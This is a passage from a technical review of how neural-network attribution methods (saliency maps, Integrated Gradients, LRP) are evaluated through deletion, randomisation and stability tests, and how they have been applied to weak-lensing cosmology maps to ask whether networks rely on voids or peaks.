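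Redundancy also explains why the test seems to favour blurry maps. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) reports a ROAR test on small photographs in which Grad-CAM slightly beat the paper's own, finer method. The researchers suspected that smoothness was the reason, and the difference disappeared when they smoothed their maps. Erasing pixels according to a blurred map removes a whole patch, whereas a speckled map leaves neighbouring pixels that a new network can use to fill in the gaps. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) finds the same bias towards blurry maps in ROAR and in ROAD, a related test that fills the holes by interpolation.

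The shape of the erased area can also reveal the answer. If a map marks the ventricles in every brain, erasing the marked voxels leaves a hole shaped like the ventricles, and a new network could estimate age from that shape. Erasing voxels in random order leaves no such shape, which may be one reason why a random ranking is hard to outperform.

### Filling the holes with adversarial values

Hsieh, Fang and Wei (2026), in *AIM*, avoid both retraining and blank patches. They first make an adversarial copy of the image, by taking ten small steps that each increase the classifier's error while keeping every pixel close to its original value. They then copy pixels from the adversarial image $x^{\text{adv}}$ into the original:

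$$x' = (1-M)\,x + M\,x^{\text{adv}},$$

where the mask $M$ is 1 for the selected pixels and 0 elsewhere. They do this once from the top of the ranking and once from the bottom, and measure the gap between the two accuracy curves. A random ranking should produce no gap, which gives them a check on the masking itself:

| Type of data | Gap for a random ranking, adversarial values | Interpolation | Zeros |
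|---|---|---|---|
| Images | 0.000 | 0.022 | −0.001 |
| Audio spectrograms | 0.001 | 0.088 | 0.002 |
| Brain-wave recordings, by time window | 0.003 | 0.006 | 0.126 |

Adversarial values pass everywhere in this table, but zeros also pass on images. Zeros failed a second check, which tests whether the two deletion orders rank the attribution methods similarly. On ImageNet, the rank correlation for zeros was between −0.62 and −0.31, depending on the network, so methods that ranked high in one order tended to rank low in the other. The correlation was 0.49 to 0.61 for adversarial values and 0.76 to 0.82 for interpolation. Hsieh and colleagues found adversarial values the most consistent in 30 of 48 comparisons, but most of those 30 used sound or brain waves, so the case for using adversarial values on images is weaker than that count suggests.

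The adversarial version also changes what the test measures. Each adversarial value differs slightly from the original in the direction that raises the error, so swapping it in has an effect roughly proportional to the size of that pixel's gradient, which favours maps of sensitivity. Setting a pixel to zero comes closer to testing its contribution against a reference of zero. Some of the results fit this account. For the electrodes in brain-wave recordings, squared SmoothGrad came first with adversarial values and Integrated Gradients came first with zeros.

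These are all classification tasks. For a regressor, a researcher could make two adversarial copies of an image, one that raises the output and one that lowers it, and compare each change with the sign of the gradient. Passing this test would show that the map finds the pixels where slight changes affect the output most, but not how many years or millimetres each pixel contributed.

### The right output by another route

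Even when the output changes exactly as a map predicts, the network may be using a different internal calculation for the altered image. Zhang and McMillan demonstrated this by building maps solely to score well. Their optimiser adjusts a set of nested masks until the visible pixels give the highest possible insertion score. On ImageNet with a ResNet-50, these maps scored 0.849, compared with 0.566 for the best established method, but they were fragmented and noisy.

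To trace how the network reached its prediction, the researchers switched off feature maps in the last block before the classification layer. For each intact photograph, they switched off one feature map at a time, always choosing the one that lowered the class probability most, until that probability had halved. They then repeated the insertion test with those feature maps off. The optimised maps kept 82% of their insertion score, while established methods such as Grad-CAM kept 38% to 46%. So with the optimised maps, the network reached the right class largely without the features that had supported it in the original photograph.

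Another check was to run the optimiser on an all-black image. The optimiser produced patterns that made the ResNet-50 predict the requested class for 97.1% of targets, although the original image contained nothing to recognise.

The researchers made these maps to exploit the score, so the result doesn't mean that Grad-CAM or Integrated Gradients exploits it too. A team that tunes a method, or picks one of many, by its insertion score runs a greater risk of exploiting it. A deletion test gives some protection, since the optimised maps did worse on it than any established method on that network. The feature-map check creates unnatural states inside the network by switching off feature maps, and Zhang and McMillan set no threshold for an acceptable result. They tested only classifiers. A version for regression could switch off the feature maps whose removal moves the predicted quantity furthest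 towards its reference value, and measure how much of the signed change remains.

### Scrambling the weights

A map that is supposed to explain what a network has learned should change when that learning is removed. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* describes two tests based on this idea. In the first, researchers replace the trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and compare the maps before and after. In the second, they shuffle the labels of the training images, which for a brain-age network would be the ages assigned to the scans, and train a new network until it has memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels.

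Maps from the gradient and Grad-CAM changed substantially when the network's weights were randomized, but maps from guided backpropagation hardly changed. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, which involves no training. A brain map that fails this test could trace the ventricles clearly without containing any information about how the network estimates age.

The Integrated Gradients and Input×Gradient maps still resembled the originals after several layers had been randomized, both by eye and in rank correlations of magnitudes. The outline of a bird, for example, remained visible. When the signs were kept, which is the relevant comparison for regression, the correlation dropped to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. The two results differ because multiplying by the input copies its outlines onto the map, while the network determines which parts are positive.

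In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) accept the basic idea but object to ranking methods by how much their maps change. They prove that noise gets nearly the best possible score, because two unrelated noise patterns are not similar. A method with noisy maps can therefore score higher than a better method.

They also argue that part of a faithful map should stay the same when the network's weights are scrambled. If the lower layers don't respond to a patch of plain background, no choice of weights above them can make that patch matter. Many networks have skip connections, which carry values past a layer unchanged. In a ResNet-34, scrambling a layer with a skip connection around it left the outputs strongly correlated with the original ones, so a faithful map should change little.

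Strong activations also tend to stay influential when the weights are randomized. If one group of neurons is ten times as active as another of the same size, and random weights give the stronger group a positive weighted sum, their theorem gives the weaker group only about a 3% chance of having a larger sum. If the ventricles strongly activate the lower layers of a brain network, they may therefore stay bright in a faithful map of the network after its weights are randomized.

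Binder and colleagues support their case with an occlusion test on 1,000 photographs, in which guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP beat the gradient methods that had done better under scrambling. This evidence is weaker than the mathematics because some of the researchers helped develop LRP and occluding whole patches has its own biases.

They propose two repairs: comparing maps only over pixels to which the unscrambled layers respond, and leaving out the part of the map that passes through skip connections. Both must be fitted to the particular network and, the researchers admit, are hard to define formally. The earlier *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) changes the task instead. Each image contains two objects, such as a digit and a shape, and separate networks learn to recognise one or the other. A good map should move to the object that determines the label.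 Guided backpropagation and the plain gradient both passed these tests, so guided backpropagation's earlier failure may depend partly on the images.

A useful yes-or-no test is to scramble all the network's weights and check whether the signed map changes. If the map stays the same even though the network's output has changed completely, it is unsuitable for studying what the network learned in training. If the map changes, it depends on the weights in some way, but it may still be noise.

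### Repeating the training

Suppose two neighbouring stretches of ocean, P and Q, always warm together, and in one year they add a total of 4 mm to the rainfall forecast. One trained network might get all 4 mm from P, while another, equally accurate, gets 1 mm from P and 3 mm from Q. Only the total is repeatable across networks, so only the total supports a claim about the ocean.

A researcher can train ten networks from different random starts and look for the region size at which their maps begin to agree. A pattern that the maps share at that scale isn't an accident of one training run, but it may still come from a fault in the method, since maps that merely trace the ventricles would also agree. If the maps disagree, a map from a single network describes only that network.

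Attribution methods often agree poorly with one another. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Some of that disagreement is legitimate, because some methods measure sensitivity and others measure contribution.

### Small changes to the image

A stable map changes little when the image changes by less than the measurement error. A map can be unstable because the method uses random sampling, which a researcher can detect by running the method again on the same image. In *A Benchmark Study on the Reliability of Explainability Methods*, SmoothGrad was the least stable of the 11 methods on all three ImageNet networks, although its purpose is to reduce noise. Some of this instability may come from the fresh noise in each run, since the study averaged over only 25 noisy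 copies of each image. On retinal scans with a ResNet-50, SmoothGrad was the second most stable method.

A map can also be unstable because the physical system is unstable. Two starting states of the atmosphere might differ by less than the measurement error, yet produce 10 mm and 30 mm of rain in a simulator. If a network forecasts both correctly and both maps use the same reference, the total contributions must differ by 20 mm, so the maps must differ too. The region between the wings of the Lorenz system is similarly sensitive to small differences in the starting state. If the simulator instead produces 10 mm and 10.1 mm, with nearly the same sensitivities, and the network's forecasts agree but its map changes completely, the cause is either the network's jagged gradients or the attribution method.

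A stability score that penalises every change would give a faithful map a lower score in the first case. It would also give a perfect score to a map that never changes, so a high score means little without evidence that the map responds to anything.

Bommer, Kretschmer and colleagues (2023), in *Finding the right XAI method*, tested attribution methods for stability, deletion-type faithfulness and randomisation together on climate data. They trained a small convolutional network and a fully connected one on simulated yearly temperature maps from 1920 to 2080, and compared each method's scores with those of a random map. Integrated Gradients, Input×Gradient and LRP were stable and scored well on faithfulness, but less well on randomisation. The gradient, SmoothGrad and two related methods that add noise to the network's weights were about as stable, but scored better on randomisation and worse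 on faithfulness.

The trade-off may come from the tests as much as from the methods. Masking pixels favours contributions, and scrambling favours noisy maps, as Binder and colleagues showed. Bommer and colleagues found that several of the rankings also depended on the type of network. They recommend repeating the evaluation for each research task instead of choosing one method for all tasks.

Their networks are classifiers that assign each input map to a decade. The predicted year is the average of the decades' central years, weighted by their probabilities. For example, if the decade centred on 2005 has a probability of 0.6 and the one centred on 2015 has 0.4, the predicted year is 2009. The heatmaps explain the predicted decade. Because the year is a weighted sum, a researcher could explain it directly, and the deletion test would then measure a signed change in years.

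### A limit on what contributions can reveal

Even a map of contributions that does well on these tests cannot answer some questions. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) consider a user who wants to know how the output would respond if one pixel changed by up to $\delta$ while the others stayed fixed. Using only the map, the user must decide between two possible responses, such as the output rising or falling.

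The theorem applies to methods with two properties. One is conservation, measured from the average output at the reference. The other is that if the network is a sum of functions, one per pixel, each pixel gets the score it would get from its own function alone. Integrated Gradients and Shapley values have both properties.

There are also two assumptions. The first is that the pixel can take values beyond the range of interest on both sides, and that the reference puts some weight on those values. The second is that the set of possible networks is rich enough to combine any response inside the range with simple piecewise linear behaviour outside it. Large ReLU networks meet the second assumption for piecewise linear responses.

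Under these conditions, every rule for deciding from the map satisfies

$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}.$$

Here specificity is the worst-case chance of correctly accepting the first response, and sensitivity, in the statistical sense, is the worst-case chance of correctly detecting the second. A coin flip gives ½ for both, so no rule based on the map has a better guarantee than guessing.

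A one-pixel example shows why. Suppose the pixel's value is 10, its reference is 0 and $\delta$ = 1. Network U's output rises from 0 to 4 as the pixel goes from 0 to 9, then rises by 1 per unit, reaching 5 at 10. Network D's output rises from 0 to 6 over the same range, then falls by 1 per unit, also reaching 5 at 10. The pixel's contribution is therefore 5 in both networks, but raising the pixel by $\delta$ to 11 increases U's output to 6 and decreases D's to 4.

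The theorem therefore means that a positive contribution doesn't guarantee that changing the pixel further in the same direction would raise the output, and that a zero doesn't prove the network ignores the pixel. Bilodeau and colleagues extend the theorem to groups of pixels, so summing the scores over an ocean basin doesn't avoid the problem. The theorem doesn't make the contributions wrong, since both networks' outputs did rise by 5 from the reference. It also doesn't show that attribution methods must disagree with each other, although Sarpong and Commey summarise it that way.

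The guarantee concerns the worst case over all possible networks, and trained networks may be better behaved. The researchers found that for the family of functions $ax^n - x$, with $a$ drawn at random and the reference within a certain range, the sign of the contribution at $x = 1$ differs from the sign of the slope at least a quarter of the time. They also trained networks on eight real datasets. On images, Integrated Gradients and Shapley-based scores came close to random guessing, but so did the gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME. These experiments changed single pixels, which seldom affect an image classifier much, so they provide little evidence about whole regions.

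The theorem does not apply to linear models. The researchers also prove that, for a sufficiently small change to the input, the gradient distinguishes without error between pixels that matter and pixels that don't. For larger changes, they recommend altering the input many times and recording the network's output. A forecaster could test 20 amounts of warming in each of 20 ocean regions with 400 runs of the network, far fewer than a pixel-by-pixel occlusion map needs. The altered fields must still be realistic, or the results will describe the network's behaviour on oceans unlike those in its training data.

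## Weak-lensing maps and the density of matter in the universe

A forecaster can raise the temperature of one stretch of ocean in the input and rerun the network because that stretch is in the same place on every map. Maps of the distant universe have no such fixed regions. Two simulated universes with the same density of matter have galaxy clusters in different places, so a heatmap for one map doesn't show which locations matter in another. Cosmologists therefore ask what kind of structure a network uses, such as dense clusters or empty voids.

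### What the maps contain

Weak gravitational lensing is the slight distortion of distant galaxies' images by the matter that their light passes on its way to us. Astronomers use the shapes of millions of galaxies to compute a map of the convergence, κ, which is roughly the amount of matter along each line of sight compared with the average. Galaxy clusters appear as high peaks, and voids have negative values.

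A network can estimate two properties of the universe from such a map. The first is the mean matter density, $\Omega_m$, given as a fraction of the critical density, at which space is flat. It is about 0.3 in our universe. The second is the strength of clustering, $\sigma_8$, which measures how much the density varies between regions with a radius of about 39 million light-years. It is about 0.8. Increasing the matter density while weakening the clustering leaves the maps similar, so cosmologists often report $S_8 = \sigma_8\sqrt{\Omega_m/0.3}$, the combination that lensing measures best.

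Zorrilla Matilla and colleagues studied a network trained on simulated maps of 101 cosmologies, each defined by a pair of values for $\Omega_m$ and $\sigma_8$. Each cosmology had 512 maps of 512 × 512 pixels, and each map covered a square of sky 3.5° wide. One version of the network was trained on noiseless maps and the other on maps with shape noise, which arises because galaxies aren't perfectly round even before lensing.

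Before explaining the network, they checked that it had learned something the standard statistics miss. They described each map with 100 standard numbers: its power spectrum (how strongly the map varies at each angular scale), its peak counts, and its Minkowski functionals (the area, boundary length and connectedness of the regions above a threshold). Adding the network's two outputs to these numbers shrank the range of plausible values for $\Omega_m$ and $\sigma_8$ by about 20%, with or without noise. The resulting range was smaller than the range from the power spectrum alone by 93% without noise and by about two-thirds with it.

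### Choosing between seven methods

The seven attribution methods they tried disagreed about whether peaks or voids mattered. The researchers randomised all the network's weights and measured how strongly each method's new map correlated with the original:

| Method | Brightest areas | Correlation after randomisation |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Around voids | −0.002 |
| Input×Gradient | Around voids | −0.003 |
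| LRP-ε | Around voids | −0.011 |
| Guided backpropagation | Peaks | 0.152 |
| LRP-αβ | Peaks | 0.463 |
| Deep Taylor decomposition | Peaks | 0.882 |
| Deconvnet | Checkerboard pattern | −0.731 |

They kept only the gradient and Input×Gradient, whose correlations were statistically indistinguishable from zero. This choice largely determined the result, because the three methods that highlighted peaks would have suggested the opposite conclusion about the noiseless network. They rejected LRP-ε for a correlation of −0.011, which is tiny but statistically significant in a map of 262,144 pixels, even though the LRP-ε map looked almost the same as the Input×Gradient map.

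### Voids without noise, peaks with it

To turn thousands of heatmaps into a statement about structure, the researchers sorted the pixels by convergence and added up the squared scores in each range. The attribution of a range $B$, as a share of the total, is

$$A_B=\frac{\sum_{i\in B}\big(S_{i,\Omega_m}^2+S_{i,\sigma_8}^2\big)}{\sum_{i}\big(S_{i,\Omega_m}^2+S_{i,\sigma_8}^2\big)},$$

where $S_{i,\Omega_m}$ and $S_{i,\sigma_8}$ are the scores of pixel $i$ for the two outputs. The shares changed drastically with noise:

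| Maps | Range of convergence | Gradient | Input×Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noiseless | Below zero | 86% | 83% |
| Noisy | Below zero | 13% | 2% |
| Noisy | Above three standard deviations | 36% | 68% |

The abstract gives 69% to 86% for the first row, so the Input×Gradient figure may be 69% instead of 83%. Even 69% would be higher than the figure for a network equally sensitive to every pixel. For such a network, the squared Input×Gradient score of a pixel would be proportional to $\kappa^2$, and the few high peaks contain most of the total $\kappa^2$ in a noiseless map.

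The shift towards peaks makes sense given the size of the noise. The ranges the researchers used for their statistics imply that the true convergence has a standard deviation of about 0.012, while the noise has one of about 0.015 even after smoothing. The density of matter can't fall below zero, so few pixels are more than two standard deviations below average, at about −0.023. Peaks have no such limit and can reach 0.070. Noise alone would push about 5% of pixels, or 14,000 per map, down to −0.023, but fewer than one in a million up to 0.070. A network trained on noisy maps should therefore do better if it gives dark pixels less weight.

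Evidence in the paper that doesn't depend on heatmaps supports the same conclusion. With noise, the network's outputs correlated more strongly with the number of high peaks. The connectedness statistic, which is particularly sensitive to voids, was by far the most informative on noiseless maps but lost its lead when noise was added.

### What squaring discards

The researchers squared the scores so that positive and negative ones wouldn't cancel. As a result, their percentages don't show whether more matter in a void would raise or lower the predicted density. The squares also don't add up to the prediction, and adding the two outputs hides any difference between what the network uses to predict $\Omega_m$ and what it uses to predict $\sigma_8$.

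Squaring increases the weight of a few strong scores relative to many weak ones. Suppose two neighbouring pixels have sensitivities of 10 and −10, and ten others have sensitivities of 3. Raising the convergence of the first two by the same small amount does not change the network's output, while raising the other ten by that amount changes it by 30 times the amount. But the squared sensitivities add up to 200 for the pair and 90 for the ten. This is a realistic concern because the researchers smoothed the maps over a width of more than two pixels, which makes neighbouring pixels rise and fall together, and training does little to control a network's separate sensitivities to such pixels.

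### When the signal is a texture

A more basic difficulty is that the evidence for a given matter density may not be in any particular pixel. Consider a network that computes only the average squared value of a four-pixel map. For the map (3, −1, −1, −1), the output is 12/4 = 3, and moving the 3 to any other pixel gives the same output. The gradients are (1.5, −0.5, −0.5, −0.5), so the pixel with value 3 accounts for 75% of the squared gradient and 96% of the squared Input×Gradient score. A reader of these heatmaps would conclude that the network detects peaks, although it measures only how much the whole map varies.

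Could the noisy lensing result come from something this simple? For a map with a bell-shaped distribution of values, the expected shares above three standard deviations are easy to calculate:

| Network | Gradient | Input×Gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Equally sensitive to every pixel | 0.1% | 1.5% |
| Measures only the average squared value | 1.5% | 5.5% |
| Lensing network on noisy maps | 36% | 68% |

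Lensing maps have more high pixels than a bell curve would give, so the values in the first two rows are somewhat too low. The gap is still wide, and neither simple network would give voids so much less attribution than peaks. The lensing network therefore seems to respond specifically to peaks. But it may be counting them over the whole map, in which case no individual peak explains its prediction.

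Several experiments suggest that the arrangement of pixels in a map matters less than one might expect. Aymerich, Kacprzak and Refregier (2025), in *Interpretability of deep-learning methods applied to large-scale structure surveys*, shuffled all the pixels of noisy lensing maps before training a network on them. Shuffling preserves only the distribution of pixel values, but the network still constrained $S_8$ about as well as one that used the power spectrum. It did much worse than a network trained on intact maps, so the arrangement carries some information.

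Zhong, Gatti and Jain (2024), in *Improving Convolutional Neural Networks for Cosmological Fields with Random Permutation*, shuffled the feature maps in a network's deep layers, which keeps small-scale patterns but scrambles their positions. This improved the constraints on $S_8$ by 30%. Part of the improvement probably comes from making overfitting harder, but the result also shows that a network can perform well without information about where on the map its features occurred.

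The clearest case is a network trained to detect the effect of neutrinos, light particles that slightly weaken the clustering of matter. In *Massive νs through the CNN lens*, Golshan and Bayer (2024) trained a classifier to distinguish simulated universes with massless neutrinos from ones with a total neutrino mass of 0.1 eV. It reached almost 100% accuracy on the best maps. When they rescaled the maps so that both kinds of universe had the same average power spectrum and trained again, accuracy fell to between 50% and 60%, where guessing gives 50%. Nearly all the usable information was therefore available from the power spectrum, which contains no positions. Integrated Gradients still gave the highest scores to the extreme pixels, much as in the four-pixel example.

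Researchers tried pixel heatmaps on simulated radio maps of early hydrogen but gave up on them. *Mitigating Simulator Dependence in AI Parameter Inference for the Epoch of Reionization* (2026) reports that neither gradient maps nor Integrated Gradients helped explain why some networks did better than others, because such tools highlight local features while cosmological analysis mostly depends on statistics of the whole image.

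### Scores for spatial frequencies

One alternative is to score the components of an image that carry the texture. Singh, Ha and colleagues (2020), in *Transformation Importance with Applications to Cosmology*, transform the image $x$ with an invertible transformation $T$, such as the Fourier transform, which writes the image as a sum of waves. They then explain

$$f' = f\circ T^{-1}\quad\text{at}\quad s = M\odot T(x).$$

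The function $f'$ takes the strengths of the waves, turns them back into an image and runs the original network $f$ on it. The mask $M$ selects the waves to score, such as all waves in a band of wavelengths. The method needs no retraining and works with most attribution methods.

A four-pixel map shows the advantage. Suppose a network measures only the strength of fine stripes,

$$f = \Big(\frac{x_1-x_2+x_3-x_4}{4}\Big)^2,$$

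and the map (3, 1, −1, −3) is the sum of fine stripes (1, −1, 1, −1) and a broad slope (2, 2, −2, −2). The output is 1. Integrated Gradients with a zero reference gives the pixels (0.75, −0.25, −0.25, 0.75), as if the outer pixels raised the output and the inner ones lowered it. That pattern comes from the slope, which doesn't affect the output at all. Applied to the two components, the same method gives 1 to the stripes and 0 to the slope.

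Singh and colleagues trained a network on 100,000 lensing maps to predict the matter density $\Omega_m$, with an R² of 0.92. They attributed its predictions using contextual decomposition, which splits each neuron's value into the part that comes from a selected frequency band and the part from everything else. On artificial data where one known frequency determined the answer, this method identified the wrong frequency 0.4% of the time, compared with 3.6% for DeepLIFT and 4.2% for Integrated Gradients.

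On the lensing maps, the scores peaked near a multipole of 10,000, which corresponds to waves about 2 arcminutes long (an arcminute is a sixtieth of a degree). The researchers link this scale to galaxy clusters. The peak was stronger in universes with more matter, and no single scale stood out in those with less.

They hoped to confirm that the network uses real physics instead of artefacts of the simulation, and they argue that the peak lies at scales the simulations still resolve. This is only partly reassuring, because the pixels are 0.8 arcminutes wide. The shortest wave they can show along a row is therefore 1.6 arcminutes long, not much shorter than the waves the network relied on most. They also mention no shape noise, which affects fine detail most. In the noisy maps of Aymerich and colleagues, the most informative structures were about 40 to 60 million light-years across, and smoothing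 away smaller ones did no harm, but the pixels in those maps were too coarse to show 2-arcminute waves even before smoothing.

Scores for frequency bands also can't show whether voids or peaks matter more, because turning every peak into a void and every void into a peak leaves the strength of each wave unchanged.

### Scores for groups of pixels

Scoring groups of pixels keeps voids and clusters separate. You, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Sum-of-Parts*, begin with a proof that scores for single inputs must fail when inputs act together. The simplest case is the product $x_1x_2$ with both inputs equal to 1. Adding either input alone to a blank image changes nothing, but adding both raises the output by 1. If the scores are $a$ and $b$, the total error over these three cases is

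$$|a| + |b| + |1-a-b| \ge 1,$$

whatever $a$ and $b$ are. A single score of 1 for the pair has no error. For the larger functions that You and colleagues tested, the smallest possible error grew roughly exponentially with the number of inputs.

Their method builds a new model around a trained network $h$. One added component picks up to 20 overlapping groups, each covering 20% of the image. The original network makes a prediction from each group alone, with the rest of the image blanked out, and another component assigns the groups weights $c_i$ that add up to 1. The final output is

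$$f(x)=\sum_i c_i\,h(g_i\odot x),$$

where $g_i$ is the mask of group $i$. The weights are part of the calculation, so nobody has to estimate them afterwards.

For lensing maps, You and colleagues called a group a void if it lay mostly below the average convergence, and a cluster if it lay mostly above three standard deviations. The average weights were:

| Output | Voids | Clusters |
|---|---|---|
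| $\Omega_m$ | 50.7% | 34.0% |
| $\sigma_8$ | 41.5% | 28.5% |

Many voids had a weight of 100%, so the model based its whole prediction on that one group, while clusters usually shared the weight with other groups. You et al. see this as agreeing with the earlier result for low-noise maps.

The agreement is weaker than it seems because these figures are average weights of groups, whereas the earlier percentages are shares of squared sensitivity. The weights also describe the new model, which had a mean squared error of 0.025, compared with 0.009 for the original network. Unlike the original network, the new model has to work from fifths of a map, and it may rely on voids because they easily fill a fifth, while clusters are small and rare.

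### Whether later studies agree

Studies from 2024 and 2025 support the finding for noisy maps better than the one for noiseless maps:

| Study | Maps | Without noise | With noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zorrilla Matilla and colleagues | Lensing | Voids dominate | Peaks dominate |
| Golshan and Bayer | Lensing, neutrino mass | About equal, peaks slightly ahead | Voids lose most information |
| Aymerich and colleagues | Lensing | Not tested | Peaks matter most |
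| Lahiry and colleagues | Matter density | Voids matter through their area | Not tested |

Golshan and Bayer's classifier still gave high scores to the darkest pixels of noisy maps, but many of those pixels were dark only because of the noise. When the researchers sorted the pixels by their true convergence instead, the voids no longer stood out. Their three best networks also produced different heatmaps of the same map, some of which highlighted voids and others peaks. A finding based on one trained network, such as the 2020 result, could therefore be partly an accident of training.

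Aymerich and colleagues split noisy maps into low, middle and high convergence and trained a new network on each part, without using heatmaps. The middle range was the least informative, although it covered 60% of the area. A network that received only the peaks and the strengths of the waves did as well as one that received the full maps. They state that their results disagree with the 2020 finding for noiseless maps, but they didn't test that finding, because all their maps contained noise.

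Lahiry, Bayer and Villaescusa-Navarro (2025), in *Interpreting Cosmological Information from Neural Networks in the Hydrodynamic Universe*, come closest to testing that finding. They used noiseless maps of matter density from simulations that include gas and stars. Integrated Gradients marked both the deep voids and the dense clusters, with clusters marked slightly more strongly for $\sigma_8$. The researchers then replaced all pixels above a chosen density with random values and retrained the network. Accuracy hardly fell even when they kept only pixels below half the average density. But when they compared dense and empty regions with the same number of pixels, the dense ones were at least as informative, so voids seem to matter largely because they cover so much of the map.

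Lahiry and colleagues acknowledge that a patch of random pixels still shows where a cluster was, so a network trained on "voids alone" can use the clusters' positions and outlines. Their maps also show thin slices of the universe, whereas lensing adds up matter over billions of light-years. The result makes it plausible that voids are important in noiseless lensing maps, but it doesn't confirm that they account for over 80% of the attribution. The review *Machine-learning applications for weak-lensing cosmology* (2026) repeats the better-supported claim that networks rely mainly on high convergence when shape noise is present.

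### Explaining by statistics

If a network's information lies in statistics of the whole map, cosmologists can compare the network with those statistics directly. *Field-level inference under pressure* (Embil Villagra, Bayer and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison on 10,000 simulated maps of hot gas in galaxy clusters. On noiseless maps, the network constrained the cosmology more tightly than standard statistics. With the noise expected from the Simons Observatory, a set of telescopes in Chile, the power spectrum and Minkowski functionals together did about as well as the network. For such maps, cosmologists could use the statistics instead of a network that needs explaining, but the 20% gain on noisy lensing maps shows that this won't always work.

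Another option is to build the statistics into the network. Gong, Halder and colleagues (2024) designed *C3NN*, a convolutional network whose outputs correspond to correlation functions, which measure how the values at two, three or more points vary together. They used it to distinguish two kinds of dark energy in simulated lensing maps. *C3NN-SBI* (2026) extends the approach to estimating cosmological parameters.

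Explanations of this kind contain no positions, so they can miss a fault that is always in the same place. Pixel heatmaps can still reveal such faults. *Explaining Neural Networks on the Sky* (2026) applied SHAP, a method based on Shapley values, to a network that classifies maps of the cosmic microwave background, the oldest light in the universe. Astronomers blank out the part of these maps that the Milky Way covers, and a network could learn to use the edge of the blank area. The heatmaps showed no significant effect along that edge. The paper also concludes that the network has found the physical signal, because bright areas of the heatmaps "seem to track slightly" the expected pattern. This evidence is much weaker, since the match is slight and was judged by eye.
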